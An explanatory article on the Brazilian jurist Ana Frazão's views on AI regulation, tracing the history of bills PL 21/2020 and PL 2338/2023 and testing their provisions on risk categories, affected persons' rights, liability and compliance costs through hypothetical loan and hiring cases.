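# Ana Frazão on Brazil's AI bills PL 21/2020 and PL 2338/2023

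## Who is Ana Frazão, and what are the two AI bills?

Ana Frazão is a Brazilian lawyer who teaches civil and commercial law at the University of Brasília (UnB). She writes the column "Constituição, Empresa e Mercado" (Constitution, Business and Market) for JOTA, a Brazilian news site on law and politics. She favours binding rules for artificial intelligence, with stricter rules for riskier uses.

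Two bills have dominated Brazil's attempt to write a general law on AI. PL 21/2020 (PL stands for Projeto de Lei, a bill before Congress) consists mainly of principles and guidelines, and the Chamber of Deputies passed it in 2021. PL 2338/2023 bans some uses of AI, imposes extra duties on others and gives rights to people affected by AI decisions. It grew out of a draft by a commission of jurists, including Frazão, that the Senate appointed in 2022. Neither bill has become law. The Senate approved PL 2338/2023 in December 2024, and the Chamber was still discussing it on 1 October 2026, with 37 other bills attached, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

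Frazão came to AI from company and competition law. The career note printed with her *Entrevista com a Professora Ana Frazão sobre Parâmetros Éticos e Jurídicos* (2026) lists a master's degree in law and state from UnB and a doctorate in commercial law from the Pontifical Catholic University of São Paulo. She is a former director of UnB's law faculty and a former counsellor of CADE, Brazil's competition authority. Her examples reflect this background. Asked how AI is taking over human tasks, she describes something close to a new form of outsourcing, in which companies let software make core management decisions such as whom to hire, promote or dismiss, where to invest, and what price to charge.

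### How a bill passes Congress

A bill in Brazil's Congress starts in either the Chamber of Deputies or the Senate, where a member acting as rapporteur studies it and recommends what to do. The rapporteur may propose a *substitutivo*, a complete replacement text that keeps the bill's number. If the first chamber approves the bill, the other reviews it under Article 65 of the Constitution. If the second chamber approves it without changes, it goes to the President, who signs or vetoes it. If the second chamber changes it, the bill returns to the first, which decides whether to accept the changes.

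The starting chamber therefore has the last word within Congress. Each chamber can also join related bills to the most advanced one and consider them together. Silva, Pita and Costa (2022), in *Perspectivas e tendências regulatórias da Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, point out that this gives the two houses a reason to race each other on important subjects. They did so over the LGPD, the general data protection law in force since 2020, and again over AI.

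### PL 21/2020

Eduardo Bismarck, a deputy from Ceará, wrote the first bill, PL 21/2020. Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota Técnica* (2021) dates it to 4 February 2020, and Krost, in *Projeto de Lei no 21/2020 e a regulação da Inteligência Artificial*, places it in the Chamber's science and technology committee from 12 February. The Chamber eventually passed a substitutivo (substitute text) by Luisa Canziani, a deputy from Paraná. The official summary of Bismarck's bill referred to "principles, rights and duties" for the use of AI. In the version that reached the Senate, this became "foundations, principles and guidelines" for its development and application, which gives some idea of how much the two texts differ.

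The substitutivo lists values such as human-centred AI, non-discrimination, privacy, security and transparency. Article 5 limits copyright so that developers can train systems on protected works. Article 6 makes liability depend on fault by default, so a person harmed by an AI system would have to prove negligence or intent. Under Article 7, federal, state and local governments are to encourage the use of AI and prepare workers for a changed labour market. Article 8 leaves sectoral bodies to apply the guidelines under federal regulation. The bill encourages self-regulation, and FGV (2022), a technical note from the Fundação Getulio Vargas, a Brazilian university and research institute, notes that it sets no penalties for breach. The bill takes the principles-only approach, in which a law states values and guidelines but attaches few enforceable duties to them.

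The Frente Digital, a cross-party caucus on the digital economy that backed the bill, described Canziani's text as rules meant to guide the use of AI without restricting it, so as not to hold back later innovation. Silva and colleagues attribute Canziani's appointment as rapporteur to her presidency of the caucus, but the dates do not fit well. They say she became president in October 2021, when the Chamber had already passed the bill on 29 September, according to AIRES PUCRS's *Contribuições escritas a respeito dos Projetos de Lei 5051/19, 21/2020 e 872/2021*, a submission that an AI ethics society later sent to the jurists.

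The Chamber dealt with the bill under urgency rules, which shorten the committee stage. Advisers to the caucus gave Silva and colleagues a tactical reason for the hurry. In March 2021 Senator Veneziano Vital do Rêgo had filed PL 872/2021, which placed more limits on AI operations. The Senate had put it directly on the agenda of the full house because committees were not sitting during the pandemic. Business groups reacted badly. If the Senate had passed that bill first, it would have led the debate and had the final say. The Chamber secured both advantages for itself by passing PL 21/2020.

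The account is plausible, but it relies on unnamed advisers, and its writers are open critics of the bill. One of them, Marina Pita, also discloses that she worked to have the copyright exception included, the one feature of the bill that the chapter singles out for praise. The bill's lead over its rivals is easier to establish. By the end of 2021, members and the government had presented 28 bills mentioning AI, and only PL 21/2020 had passed a chamber.

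### The jurists' commission

The Senate now had three general AI bills to reconcile: the Chamber's text, PL 872/2021, and PL 5051/2019, an earlier statement of principles by Senator Styvenson Valentim. Specialists and civil society groups were already calling the Chamber's text too vague to enforce. On 17 February 2022, Senate president Rodrigo Pacheco created a commission of jurists to draft a single substitutivo for all three. Bioni, Mendes and Almeida (2025) credit him with leading the initiative, although they misdate it to 2023. Bruno Bioni and Laura Schertel Mendes both served on the commission.

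The commission's final report, Senado Federal's *Relatório Final* (2022), lists 18 members. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired the commission. Mendes, who teaches civil law at UnB, was rapporteur. The others were Frazão, Bioni, Danilo Doneda, Fabrício da Mota Alves, Miriam Wimmer, Wederson Siqueira, Claudia Lima Marques, Juliano Maranhão, Thiago Sombra, Georges Abboud, Frederico Quadros D'Almeida, Victor Marcel Pinheiro, Estela Aranha, Clara Iglesias Keller, Mariana Valente and Filipe Medon. Frazão and Sombra also taught law at UnB.

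The commission began work on 30 March 2022 with 120 days to finish, and an extension in July moved the deadline to 7 December. Over four days in April and May it held twelve public panels, where more than fifty speakers talked for over thirty hours. They included computer scientists, academic lawyers and digital rights groups, along with representatives of Google, Meta, the banks' federation and the national confederation of industry. It also received 102 written submissions from companies, public bodies, universities, civil society and individuals. An international seminar in June added more than twenty speakers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and officials of the European Commission. The Senate's consultants produced a study of more than 600 pages on AI regulators in 31 countries.

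The two bills differ on whether an AI law should contain concrete provisions or stay general, and most of the hearing speakers who addressed this question wanted concrete provisions. The Senado Federal report quotes twelve who did, four who preferred a general law, two who thought Brazil should take its time, and one who was not sure it needed an AI law at all. The commission chose whom to invite, so these numbers are not a survey of expert opinion. But the jurists did hear the case for a law of principles before they wrote something else.

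Drafting began after a stocktaking meeting on 18 May. The commission split into five groups, coordinated by Keller (concepts and principles), Wimmer (rights and governance), Bioni (risk categories and impact assessment), Valente (innovation) and Doneda (supervision and enforcement). Frazão coordinated none of them, but the report names her among seven members who took a prominent part in writing and merging the provisions. The commission unanimously approved the result on 1 December 2022 and addressed it to the president of the Senate five days later. It dedicated the report to the memory of Doneda, who had died by then.

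The draft has 45 articles and supplied most of the terms Brazilians have since used to debate AI law. It takes a risk-based approach, in which duties grow stricter as the possible harm from a use of AI grows. It prohibits uses that pose an "excessive risk" and places extra duties on "high risk" uses, which remain legal. An affected person is anyone a system's output or decision affects, including people who don't use the system, such as a loan applicant whom a bank's software rejects. Governance duties are the internal measures that suppliers and users of AI must take, such as documentation, testing, human oversight and impact assessment.

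### From draft to bill

Pacheco introduced PL 2338/2023 under his own name on 3 May 2023. Article 1 of *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (Pacheco, 2023) opens with the same words as Article 1 of the jurists' draft.

The jurists had written their text to replace three pending bills, including PL 21/2020, which the Chamber had already passed. If the Senate had adopted the text as an amendment to that bill, it would have gone back to the deputies for a final decision, and they could have restored their own version. Pacheco instead filed it as a new Senate bill, which goes to the Chamber for review, and any changes the deputies make must return to the senators. It is unclear whether he filed it separately for this reason, but doing so gave the Senate the final say that the Chamber had gained in 2021.

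In August 2023 the Senate joined the new bill to PL 21/2020 and several others and sent them to a temporary committee on AI, according to the official log of the bill's progress, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023). The committee held a hearing on the jurists' report on 17 October. Mendes, Alves, Sombra, Maranhão and Bioni spoke in support of their work on it. Frazão is not on the list of speakers.

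### Frazão's part, and her own words

Frazão helped write the draft behind PL 2338/2023, so when she praises the bill, she is partly praising her own work. Her approval shows what she thinks of the bill, but it is weaker evidence that the bill is sound than an outsider's approval would be.

The reverse inference, from the draft to her views, is weaker because eighteen people produced the text and the report does not attribute clauses to individual members. Frazão was prominent in the drafting and the vote was unanimous, but neither fact shows which provisions she proposed or which she accepted as a compromise. The draft is therefore evidence of her own position only where she has said the same thing herself.

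The interview already mentioned is the statement of hers that can be read in full. She gave it at an event at CEUB, a university centre in Brasília, on 23 October 2024, and the centre's law journal published it in 2026. Frazão was speaking about seven weeks before the Senate vote, while the rapporteur was still revising the bill, so she could not have been assessing the text the Senate approved, even though her remarks appeared in print more than a year after the vote. She refers to PL 2338 by number twice, once for its category of excessive risk and once as an attempt at regulation by risk. She never mentions PL 21/2020, so her objection to a law made only of principles has to be inferred from her general remarks there about ethics, protocols and the coercive force of law. The interview and its career note also omit her seat on the commission, which readers new to her views would have wanted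 to know about.

Her JOTA column is the natural place to look for more, but searches found no dated column by her on either bill. She may well have written some.

### Timeline to May 2023

- 4 February 2020: Eduardo Bismarck presents PL 21/2020 in the Chamber.
- March 2021: Veneziano Vital do Rêgo files PL 872/2021 in the Senate.
- 29 September 2021: The Chamber passes PL 21/2020 in Luisa Canziani's version.
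- 17 February 2022: The president of the Senate creates the jurists' commission.
- 28 April to 13 May 2022: The commission holds its public hearings.
- 9 and 10 June 2022: The international seminar takes place.
- 1 December 2022: The commission unanimously approves its report and draft.
- 3 May 2023: Rodrigo Pacheco introduces the draft as PL 2338/2023.

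## Why does Frazão think principles are not enough?

Frazão argues that a company can comply with a law of general principles without changing its conduct, because the company decides what the principles require. The text of PL 21/2020 is the natural place to test this argument, because no other Brazilian AI bill built on principles alone had got further by the time the Senate shelved it. According to the Senate's log of the bill, that happened on 10 December 2024, the day the Senate approved PL 2338/2023.

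### What PL 21/2020 asks of companies

The effect of the approved text's provisions (Câmara dos Deputados, 2023) would depend on who must act, who checks compliance, and what happens after a breach.

Article 5 defines non-discrimination as reducing the possibility that people use AI systems for discriminatory, unlawful or abusive ends. A related principle recommends that developers and operators look for and reduce biases that break existing law. Neither provision requires a company to test a system before release, keep the results or show them to anyone. Sectoral regulators would do the checking, if they chose to make rules, and the bill has no penalties of its own.

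Transparency is more concrete, because the bill words it as a right. People are entitled to know when they are communicating with an AI system and who operates it. If a system poses a relevant risk to fundamental rights, they are also entitled to know the general criteria that guide how it works. Companies may withhold trade secrets. The bill sets no deadline for a reply and creates no authority to hear complaints about a refusal.

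The liability clause, Article 6(VI), is a guideline for later rules, which should make liability depend on fault unless another law provides otherwise. Those rules should also consider how a firm can show compliance through reasonable efforts in line with international standards and best market practice. Ehrhardt Júnior and França Netto point out in *O marco regulatório da inteligência artificial no Brasil* that Bismarck's original bill had no such preference for fault. It made developers and operators responsible for a system's decisions as the law provides and according to their functions. Canziani's version added the fault rule, with exceptions for consumer relations and public bodies, where Brazilian law already imposes liability without fault.

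Suppose a bank's software refuses a woman a loan because many past borrowers from her neighbourhood defaulted, and she suspects that neighbourhood is a proxy for race. Under PL 21/2020, the bank should try to reduce such bias but has no duty to check for it. She can ask for the system's general criteria if refusing credit counts as a relevant risk to fundamental rights. The bill gives her no right to learn why she was refused or to have a person reconsider the decision. If the bank ignores her, the bill provides no complaints procedure and no fine.

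She could still sue. Brazilian courts apply the consumer code to banks, so she would probably not have to prove fault. She would still have to show that the system treated her unlawfully and that this harmed her. If similar software had rejected her job application, the consumer code would probably not help, and the bill's preference for fault-based liability would count against her. In both cases the company holds most of the evidence.

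PL 2338/2023, as Pacheco introduced it, treats the same refusal differently. Under the articles that Frazão (2024) quotes in *Regulation of artificial intelligence in Brazil*, credit rating is a high-risk use, the applicant can demand an explanation and contest the decision, and the supplier or operator is liable without proof of fault.

### Her criticism of the bill

Frazão had already criticised PL 21/2020 in a 2021 JOTA column, *Marco da Inteligência Artificial em análise* (The AI framework under analysis). Its subtitle asks whether enough risks have not already been mapped to justify adequate regulation with practical effects.

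According to Ehrhardt Júnior and França Netto, Frazão sets out to rebut the case for little or no AI regulation. She attributes the claim that rules obstruct innovation to the strategy of large companies, which profit because their practices are obscure. She answers the objection that too little is known to regulate AI by saying that research on its harmful effects has grown exponentially. She wants adequate regulation partly because small and new firms need legal certainty to compete with the technology giants. The summary is openly sympathetic to her, and some of its harsher adjectives may be Ehrhardt Júnior and França Netto's own.

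She published this column before the Senate appointed the jurists' commission, so her objections to light regulation did not begin as a defence of the draft she later helped to write.

Frazão criticizes the principles-only approach most directly in her 2024 article, which is based on an October 2023 lecture at the University of Minho in Portugal. She writes that before the jurists' draft, Brazil had bills that proposed to regulate AI by "not regulating" it. She says these bills set out general principles with little concrete content and gave companies no specific duties, so companies could satisfy the principles flexibly and in line with their own interests. She does not name the bills, but PL 21/2020 and the earlier Senate bill, PL 5051/2019, both fit the description.

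The liability clause supports her reading because it measures a firm's efforts partly against market practice, which firms themselves shape. The bill's encouragement of self-regulation through codes of conduct and good-practice guides also supports it. *Projeto de Lei sobre o desenvolvimento e aplicação de Inteligência Artificial* (2021), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, lists this encouragement among the bill's foundations and principles. The transparency right fits her description less well because it is a specific entitlement. Its weaknesses are its exceptions and the lack of anyone to enforce it.

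Frazão's later JOTA column, *A urgente necessidade de desaceleração dos avanços da IA* ("The urgent need to slow AI's advances"), appeared on 17 September 2026 (Frazão, 2026). Its subtitle refers to a recent and unexpected consensus on containing serious risks "already mapped". The headline and subtitle alone do not show whether she discusses either bill in it.

Other lawyers shared much of her criticism of PL 21/2020. Ehrhardt Júnior and França Netto report that Laura Schertel Mendes saw an "identity crisis" in the bill, which was caught between being a charter of values and a working legal instrument. Anderson Schreiber objected that it combined out-of-context provisions with imported novelties and so damaged the coherence of Brazilian law. Filipe Medon thought the liability clause was too vague about which of the many people involved in an AI system would be liable for harm. An open letter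 to the Senate in October 2021 attacked the same clause as "generalised" unaccountability. Critics also disliked how quickly the Chamber passed the bill. It took about 19 months, while the LGPD had taken eight years and Brazil's internet law seven.

Civil society groups also raised the problem of enforcement. Senado Federal's draft summary of the submissions to the jurists quotes the digital rights coalition CDR, which feared that the text would be an insufficient set of principles and ethical parameters without effective mechanisms to back them. The criticism was widespread, but not all the critics were independent of each other, since Frazão, Mendes and Medon all later sat on the commission that wrote the replacement.

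### Ethics and the force of law

In an interview at CEUB in October 2024, Frazão said that regulation is the only way to reconcile AI's benefits with the protection of fundamental rights. She said people talk a great deal about ethics and protocols, but there have been no clear changes in the market without the coercive force of law.

Frazão's concern about rights comes from companies' use of AI to make value judgements about people. These judgements affect people's access to education, work, health plans and credit, including the interest rate they pay. They are often obscure, and the people judged have no way to make an informed challenge. She sees this as a threat to liberty, equality, due process and the right to answer a case against oneself. If a voluntary code recommends that banks explain their refusals, an applicant still cannot require a bank to do so.

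She gave no study or example to support the claim about the market. Guilherme Pinheiro, a legislative consultant at the Chamber of Deputies, provides some support in *A regulação pela ética e a proposta de marco legal* (2024). He argues that self-regulation works where an industry has settled norms of good conduct and tested ways of putting them into practice. He gives CONAR, the Brazilian advertising industry's self-regulatory council, as an example, and thinks AI generally lacks both conditions. He also cites the researcher Thilo Hagendorff's comparison of 22 sets of AI ethics guidelines. Accountability, privacy, fairness and explainability appeared in 80% of them, and nearly all suggested that technical solutions existed, but only two described such solutions in any detail. The comparison doesn't measure how companies behaved after adopting the guidelines, but it does suggest why a company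 could sign one and carry on much as before.

### What would a new law add?

Frazão said that some people doubt even coercive rules can produce significant change, and she pointed to the LGPD as an example. Despite that law, she said, numerous unlawful practices continue and are tolerated. Regulators and the higher courts do not respond properly even when people bring these practices to them.

She also rejected the idea that Brazil is in a legal vacuum until Congress acts. The LGPD overlaps with AI regulation at many points and would already prevent a range of improper uses if companies really complied with it. She said the consumer code could also do more if properly applied.

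Under Article 20 of the LGPD, the woman who was refused a loan can request a review of a decision made solely by automated processing, including one about her credit profile. She can also ask for clear information about the criteria used, subject to trade secret protection. In this respect, existing law already gives her more than PL 21/2020 would have.

The two remarks raise a problem for Frazão. If Brazil has usable laws that its institutions fail to apply, the remedy might be better enforcement, and another statute could also go unapplied. Her answer is that regulation can be a starting point, because it makes rights and responsibilities clear and gives citizens at least minimally objective and consistent tools for defending their rights.

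This is a lower standard than the one she applies to ethics. She faults voluntary codes for failing to change the market, but defends a binding law because it gives people something to invoke even if the market changes little. As she describes it, the LGPD has not clearly changed the market either. Still, a person wronged by a company that violates the LGPD can bring a claim, however poorly the authorities handle it, whereas a breach of an ethics code usually doesn't give that person a claim by itself.

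The LGPD's right of review applies only after a decision, and only to decisions that software makes alone. PL 2338/2023 as introduced also covers recommendations and predictions, and it requires companies to assess and document their systems beforehand. These requirements would help provide the evidence the loan applicant lacks, but they would not fix weak enforcement. In her 2024 article, Frazão calls the authority that would apply the law a "touchstone" of the project but acknowledges that the bill left its nature open.

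### The case for a lighter law

Supporters of PL 21/2020 saw it as a substantive law. Congresso em Foco's *Câmara aprova auxílio social para gás de cozinha* reports that Canziani told the Chamber her text drew on the best international experience in regulating AI. She had some grounds for this in 2021. Data Privacy Brasil, a critic of the bill, noted that national initiatives had traditionally relied on soft law such as ethical frameworks, technical standards and codes of conduct. The European Commission had proposed its binding AI Act only that April.

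The argument for flexibility is that detailed duties can go out of date quickly, while general principles leave regulators room to adapt. Early rules may also burden developers to prevent harms that never occur. In the submissions to the jurists, the Latin American Internet Association raised similar worries and advised against even a prescriptive definition of AI, according to Senado Federal.

Pinheiro offers a more developed defence. He agrees with Frazão that ethics alone cannot govern AI, because nothing forces anyone to comply, and he notes that companies in the industry have answered scandals by writing their own codes of conduct. Yet he concludes that PL 21/2020 adheres strongly to the essential elements of good regulation. His criteria include a mix of self-regulation and state intervention, and liability rules based on risk.

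He and Frazão agree that AI needs a law but disagree about whether this bill is enough. Based on the provisions above, Frazão's argument is stronger. A principle in a statute gives judges and regulators something to interpret, which a company's code does not. But where the statute names no specific duty and no penalty, the company keeps much of the discretion she objects to.

In reply to the innovation objection, Frazão accepts that much about AI is unknown but says researchers have already mapped several of its risks. One example she gives is algorithmic discrimination, which she says "has long ceased to be a mere fear" and has harmed poor people, women and black people, among others. She also addresses the worry about fast-changing technology, saying a law can contain an initial list of risky uses and let an authority update it.

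Frazão, a former competition official, then uses the economic argument to support regulation. She argues that large companies with established business models do well without rules, while a small firm may hesitate to start a project until the rules are settled. A firm that takes precautions also bears costs that a careless dominant rival avoids. She adds that responsible companies should be fulfilling most of the duties for high-risk systems anyway. Parts of this passage report the commission's reasoning, but she had already made the point about small firms in her 2021 column.

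She dismisses the opposing view as more ideological than empirical, but she offers no data showing that AI regulation brings new firms into a market. Regulation could instead keep them out, because documentation and testing cost money, and a large company can spread that cost over many more customers than a start-up can. She mentions that large firms can better absorb the cost of regulatory changes, but uses this to argue against leaving the rules unsettled. The same advantage applies to the cost of compliance.

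Her final argument, which does not depend on who is right about the economics, is that innovation is good only when its benefits are proportionate to its risks and harms. If regulation stops products that exploit people or violate their fundamental rights, she considers the lost innovation "a price that must be paid".

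## How should a law treat risk, rights and company duties?

Frazão objected that the earlier AI bills gave companies no specific duties. The text of PL 2338/2023 that Pacheco introduced in May 2023, as published by the Senado Federal, gives many to suppliers, which develop AI systems to sell or to use in their own services, and to operators, which use AI in their work.

### Sorting systems by risk

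Article 13 requires the supplier to assess every AI system and classify its risk before putting it on the market or into service. If the supplier decides that the system isn't high risk, it must record how it reached that decision. The public authority in charge of the law can reclassify the system and can penalise a fraudulent, incomplete or untrue assessment. Suppliers have an obvious reason to choose the lower category when they classify their own systems.

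Article 14 bans three uses of AI as excessive risks. Nobody may use subliminal techniques that lead people to harm their own health or safety, or exploit weaknesses linked to age or disability to the same end. Public bodies may not give people a universal score for their social behaviour or personality and use it unfairly to decide who gets goods, services or benefits. The scoring ban doesn't cover private companies.

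Article 15 allows police to use continuous facial recognition in public places only if a specific federal law permits it and a judge authorises it in an individual criminal case. They must also be pursuing a crime with a maximum sentence of more than two years, looking for a victim or missing person, or catching someone in the act. Azevedo, Buarque and Pereira (2023), in a technical note for the digital rights coalition CDR, supported the bill but thought this part needed more debate. They cite reports of wrongful arrests in Brazil and a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, in which commercial systems were more accurate for white men than for Black people and women.

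Article 17 lists 14 high-risk purposes, including credit rating, access to education, essential services, medical diagnosis, policing and border control. The employment entry covers software that filters or evaluates candidates, helps decide promotions and dismissals, allocates tasks or monitors performance. Because the list classifies systems by purpose, the same language model could be high risk when it ranks applicants but not when it drafts the job advert.

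Frazão supports this graded approach. In *Interview with Professor Ana Frazão on Ethical and Legal Parameters* (Frazão, 2026), the English version of her 2024 interview at CEUB, she says that AI is not a "monolithic bloc" and that its very different risks need different treatment. Her examples of what the bill prohibits are autonomous weapons and the manipulation of vulnerable groups. Article 14 of the 2023 text doesn't mention autonomous weapons, so she may have had a later version in mind.

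### Who decides what is too risky?

The interviewers asked Frazão whether one risk-based model could work in different countries. She didn't answer yes or no. She said science alone can't settle questions of risk, because risk also depends on what a given society is willing to accept at the time. She said risk-based models therefore usually emphasise public participation.

An engineer might estimate how often a hiring system wrongly rejects qualified people. But the people affected have a claim to be heard on whether that error rate is acceptable, and whether it matters more if the errors fall mostly on one group.

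The 2023 bill requires outside consultation at some points. Under Article 18, the authority must consult the public and hold a hearing before it adds to the lists of excessive-risk and high-risk uses. Article 25 requires companies to consult interested parties when they update the impact assessment of a high-risk system, though they may simplify the process. For the first assessment, Article 24 lets the authority require participation by affected groups but does not itself require it. A company could therefore put a system into use before consulting anyone outside the firm, which fits poorly with Frazão's account of risk.

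She also relies on the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of conclusive evidence does not by itself justify leaving a possible serious harm unregulated. Opponents of regulation often say the state should wait for consistent scientific evidence, but Frazão answers that AI changes so quickly that waiting for consensus would prevent any progress on regulation, and that "sometimes, it's better to be safe than sorry". She would keep some room in the law for uncertain risks alongside those researchers have already identified.

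Frazão doesn't say how weak the evidence can be before it stops justifying a rule. A threshold matters because people can imagine a harm from almost any technology, and delaying a useful medical system also harms people. Article 24 is narrower than her argument, since it applies the precautionary principle only to systems whose effects could be irreversible or hard to reverse. The impact assessment for those systems must consider even incomplete or speculative evidence, but the article doesn't require the company to withdraw the system because of it.

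### Did the jurists copy Europe?

If acceptable risk varies between societies, Brazil has reason to be careful about importing another region's risk categories. In an opinion article in Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026), digital law specialist Priscila Ferreira argues that the bill has imported the European Union's risk levels, while Brazil lacks the institutions the EU built to operate them.

Santos's *Governança algorítmica e a responsabilidade civil dos administradores perante as sociedades empresárias* lists eight high-risk areas from the European Commission's 2021 proposal, including biometric identification, education, employment and border control. Article 17 of PL 2338/2023 covers all eight at least in part.

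The jurists anticipated this criticism in the collective statement that opens their report, published by Senado Federal, where they deny that the draft is a legal transplant. They say they wrote it for a country with deep structural inequalities, especially racism, and took its definitions of direct and indirect discrimination from the Inter-American Convention against Racism.

Bioni and Mendes later replied under their own names in *Brasil não deve copiar Europa ou Texas para regular IA* (2025), written with Virgilio Almeida, a former federal secretary for information technology policy. They describe the European law as a prescriptive text of more than 200 pages with centralised supervision. They say Brazil's bill is less prescriptive and relies on existing sectoral agencies, coordinated by the data protection authority, the ANPD.

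The jurists were defending the text the Senate had approved in December 2024. The 2023 version required the executive to designate an authority that would coordinate with sectoral regulators, without naming the body. Ferreira's point about institutions therefore applies more strongly to the bill as introduced. The jurists' reply is stronger on content, because the discrimination rules are detailed and address a Brazilian problem, even though the list of high-risk uses looks largely European.

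### What a rejected job applicant could do

Suppose a 56-year-old accountant applies for a job on a company's website, and software rejects him within minutes. The software learned from the company's past hires, most of whom were recent graduates, and it gives lower scores to people who graduated long ago.

Article 7 entitles the applicant to know in advance that software will assess him, what it is for, who operates it and what part humans play in the decision. The company must also tell him which categories of personal data the system uses and what it has done about accuracy and discrimination. A clear notice on the application page could cover most of this.

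Under Article 8, he can ask the company why it rejected him. The company must reply within 15 days, free of charge and in language he can understand, and can extend this once by another 15 days if the case is complex. It must give the main factors behind the result, the data used and their source, and how much the software contributed. If the company answers honestly, he would learn that his graduation year had counted against him.

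Trade secrecy could limit what companies explain. Article 8 has no exception for it, but Article 20 protects industrial and commercial secrets when companies explain individual results from high-risk systems. The employer might use Article 20 to withhold the weight it gave to the graduation year.

**Contestation.** Article 9 lets him challenge the result and correct wrong or outdated information about him. He can also challenge the software's reasoning if it rests on unsuitable data or unreliable statistics, or doesn't properly consider him as an individual. The right covers recommendations as well as decisions, so the employer can't avoid it by having a recruiter approve each rejection.

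**Human review.** Under Article 10, he can ask for a person to reconsider his application. If the company proves that human review is impossible, it must find another effective way to re-examine the decision. When the effects are irreversible or hard to reverse, Article 11 requires a human to make the final decision in the first place. He could argue that this applies to hiring, because a job is hard to give back once someone else has it, but the text is unclear on this.

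**Non-discrimination.** Article 12 prohibits systems that may cause unlawful discrimination, including through criteria that look neutral but disadvantage a group, and it lists age among the protected characteristics. The company could defend its criterion by showing a reasonable and legitimate aim, which would be difficult if it could only point to its record of hiring young people.

If the company won't cooperate, the applicant can go to court. He can also go to the authority, but only once the company has failed to resolve his complaint. No provision keeps the vacancy open in the meantime, so the company may have filled the post by the time he receives his explanation. He would then probably be arguing about compensation.

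These rights respond to Frazão's concern about opaque judgements. Article 17 lists two of the areas she mentions, hiring and credit. Health plans aren't listed, but they would probably count as an essential private service.

Frazão's account of bias also fits the accountant's case. She says that the more common a prejudice is, the more likely a machine-learning system is to treat it as a pattern and repeat it. She contrasts this reliance on the past with the law, which also has to allow for justice and change. She thinks constitutional protections should apply to digital platforms and other private actors as well as the state. The jurists used similar language when they described the rights chapter as a form of "informational due process".

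When her interviewers suggested that human judgement is badly flawed too, Frazão replied that only humans frame problems and reason about causes rather than just correlations. This supports human review, but it doesn't show that reviewers will be fair. The recruiter who reconsiders the accountant's application may share the old preference for young graduates or simply trust the score. Article 20 tries to address the second problem by requiring those who oversee high-risk systems to be aware that people tend to rely too much on automated results.

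### What companies must do beforehand

An employer can explain and correct a decision only if it has kept the right records. Article 19 of PL 2338/2023 sets basic duties for all AI systems, from design to retirement. Companies must be open about their use of AI, manage their data to prevent bias, respect data protection law and keep the system secure. They must also organise their training, test and validation data properly, so that they can test the system on cases it hasn't learned from.

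Article 20 also requires suppliers and operators of high-risk systems to document how the system works and the reasons for its design, log its operation automatically and test its reliability. They must check the data for gaps and distortions and take technical steps to make results explainable. The people overseeing the system must be able to override its results or switch it off. In the accountant's case, logs and tests might show that older applicants scored lower than younger ones with the same experience.

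High-risk systems also need an algorithmic impact assessment, a written study of how the system could affect people and how the company will prevent harm. Under Articles 22 to 26, qualified staff with functional independence must carry it out, and the authority decides when outsiders must do so instead. The assessors record the likely benefits, the probability and severity of harm, the number of people it could affect, the results of discrimination tests and the risk that remains after mitigation. The company sends the assessment to the authority and publishes its conclusions, except for trade secrets. Article 43 creates a public database for these documents.

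Public bodies have stricter duties than companies. Article 21 requires them to hold a public consultation and hearing before using a high-risk system, and to stop using it if they can't eliminate or substantially reduce the risks. The bill has no equivalent rule for companies. A private employer must record and justify the remaining risk, but it can keep using the system unless that use breaks another rule, such as the ban on discrimination, or the authority suspends it.

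### Liability and penalties

Under Article 27, suppliers and operators must fully compensate for the harm their systems cause, however autonomous the systems are. If the system is high risk or prohibited, they are liable even without fault, each according to its part in the harm. For other systems, the bill presumes fault, and the company has to disprove it. Article 28 excuses a company that had nothing to do with the system, or proves that the victim, a third party or an unforeseeable outside event was solely responsible.

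The accountant would therefore have to prove that he suffered harm and that the system caused it, but not that the employer or its software supplier was careless.

The authority can issue warnings, publicise violations, suspend a system, forbid the use of particular databases and impose fines. Article 36 limits a fine to R$50 million per violation and, for a private company, to 2% of its group's revenue in Brazil. If a company deals in prohibited systems, the authority must at least fine it and suspend some or all of its activities. Article 31 also requires companies to report serious incidents, including grave violations of fundamental rights.

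### The cost to small firms

Ferreira also objects that these rules will hurt start-ups most. In Jornal Empresas & Negócios, she puts the cost of compliance for a small or medium-sized European firm with a high-risk system at €50,000 to €500,000. She adds that the European Commission expected 5% to 15% of systems to be high risk, while 33% of the start-ups surveyed expected their products to be. She attributes the cost figures to unnamed industry surveys, and start-ups may be wrong about how a regulator would classify their products. Still, a small firm has to pay for advice just to find out which rules apply.

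She also warns that a R$50 million fine would put a young company out of business. The 2% limit in the 2023 text makes such a fine unlikely. A start-up with annual revenue of R$10 million and no larger group behind it would face at most R$200,000 per violation. Only a company or group with revenue of at least R$2.5 billion could be fined the full R$50 million. Suspension is a more serious threat, because a start-up may have only one product.

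Frazão worries that a small shop using a bought-in AI tool could be held liable in the same way as the company that trained it. She was criticising a version later than the 2023 text, which she says makes developers and operators jointly liable. The 2023 text limits each party's strict liability to its share of the harm. However, Article 29 leaves the consumer code in force, and that code often makes businesses jointly liable to their customers.

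Bioni and colleagues respond to the argument about cost by saying that the burden rises with the risk. A system that controls irrigation on a farm would need no impact assessment or explanations, while one that decides who gets social assistance would face stricter requirements. They expect the use of existing regulators to reduce costs over time, but give no figures.

Their answer works for a small firm that makes irrigation software, but not for one that makes hiring software, which is high risk however few people the firm employs. Article 32 lets the authority set easier conditions for small companies and start-ups, but doesn't require it to. The bill also allows regulatory sandboxes, in which firms can test products under supervision but remain liable for any harm they cause. There is a good reason not to exempt small suppliers altogether, since the accountant loses the same opportunity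 whether the software came from a start-up or a multinational. But the 2023 text leaves most of the relief for small suppliers to an authority that didn't yet exist.

### When managers hand decisions to AI

The bill covers only part of what Frazão calls a new form of outsourcing, in which AI makes and sometimes carries out core management decisions. Its high-risk list includes hiring, promotion and dismissal but not investment or pricing, even though Frazão says people long regarded pricing as the core of free enterprise.

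Company law can apply to some of these decisions through the directors who approve them. *Inteligência Artificial e Direito*, edited by Frazão and Mulholland, includes a chapter by Frazão on directors' civil liability for decisions based on AI. Its headings list two ways directors can breach their duty of diligence: choosing the wrong technology, and failing to monitor it or using it badly. An edition of the book came out in 2019, so Frazão was working on the subject before the Senate appointed the jurists.

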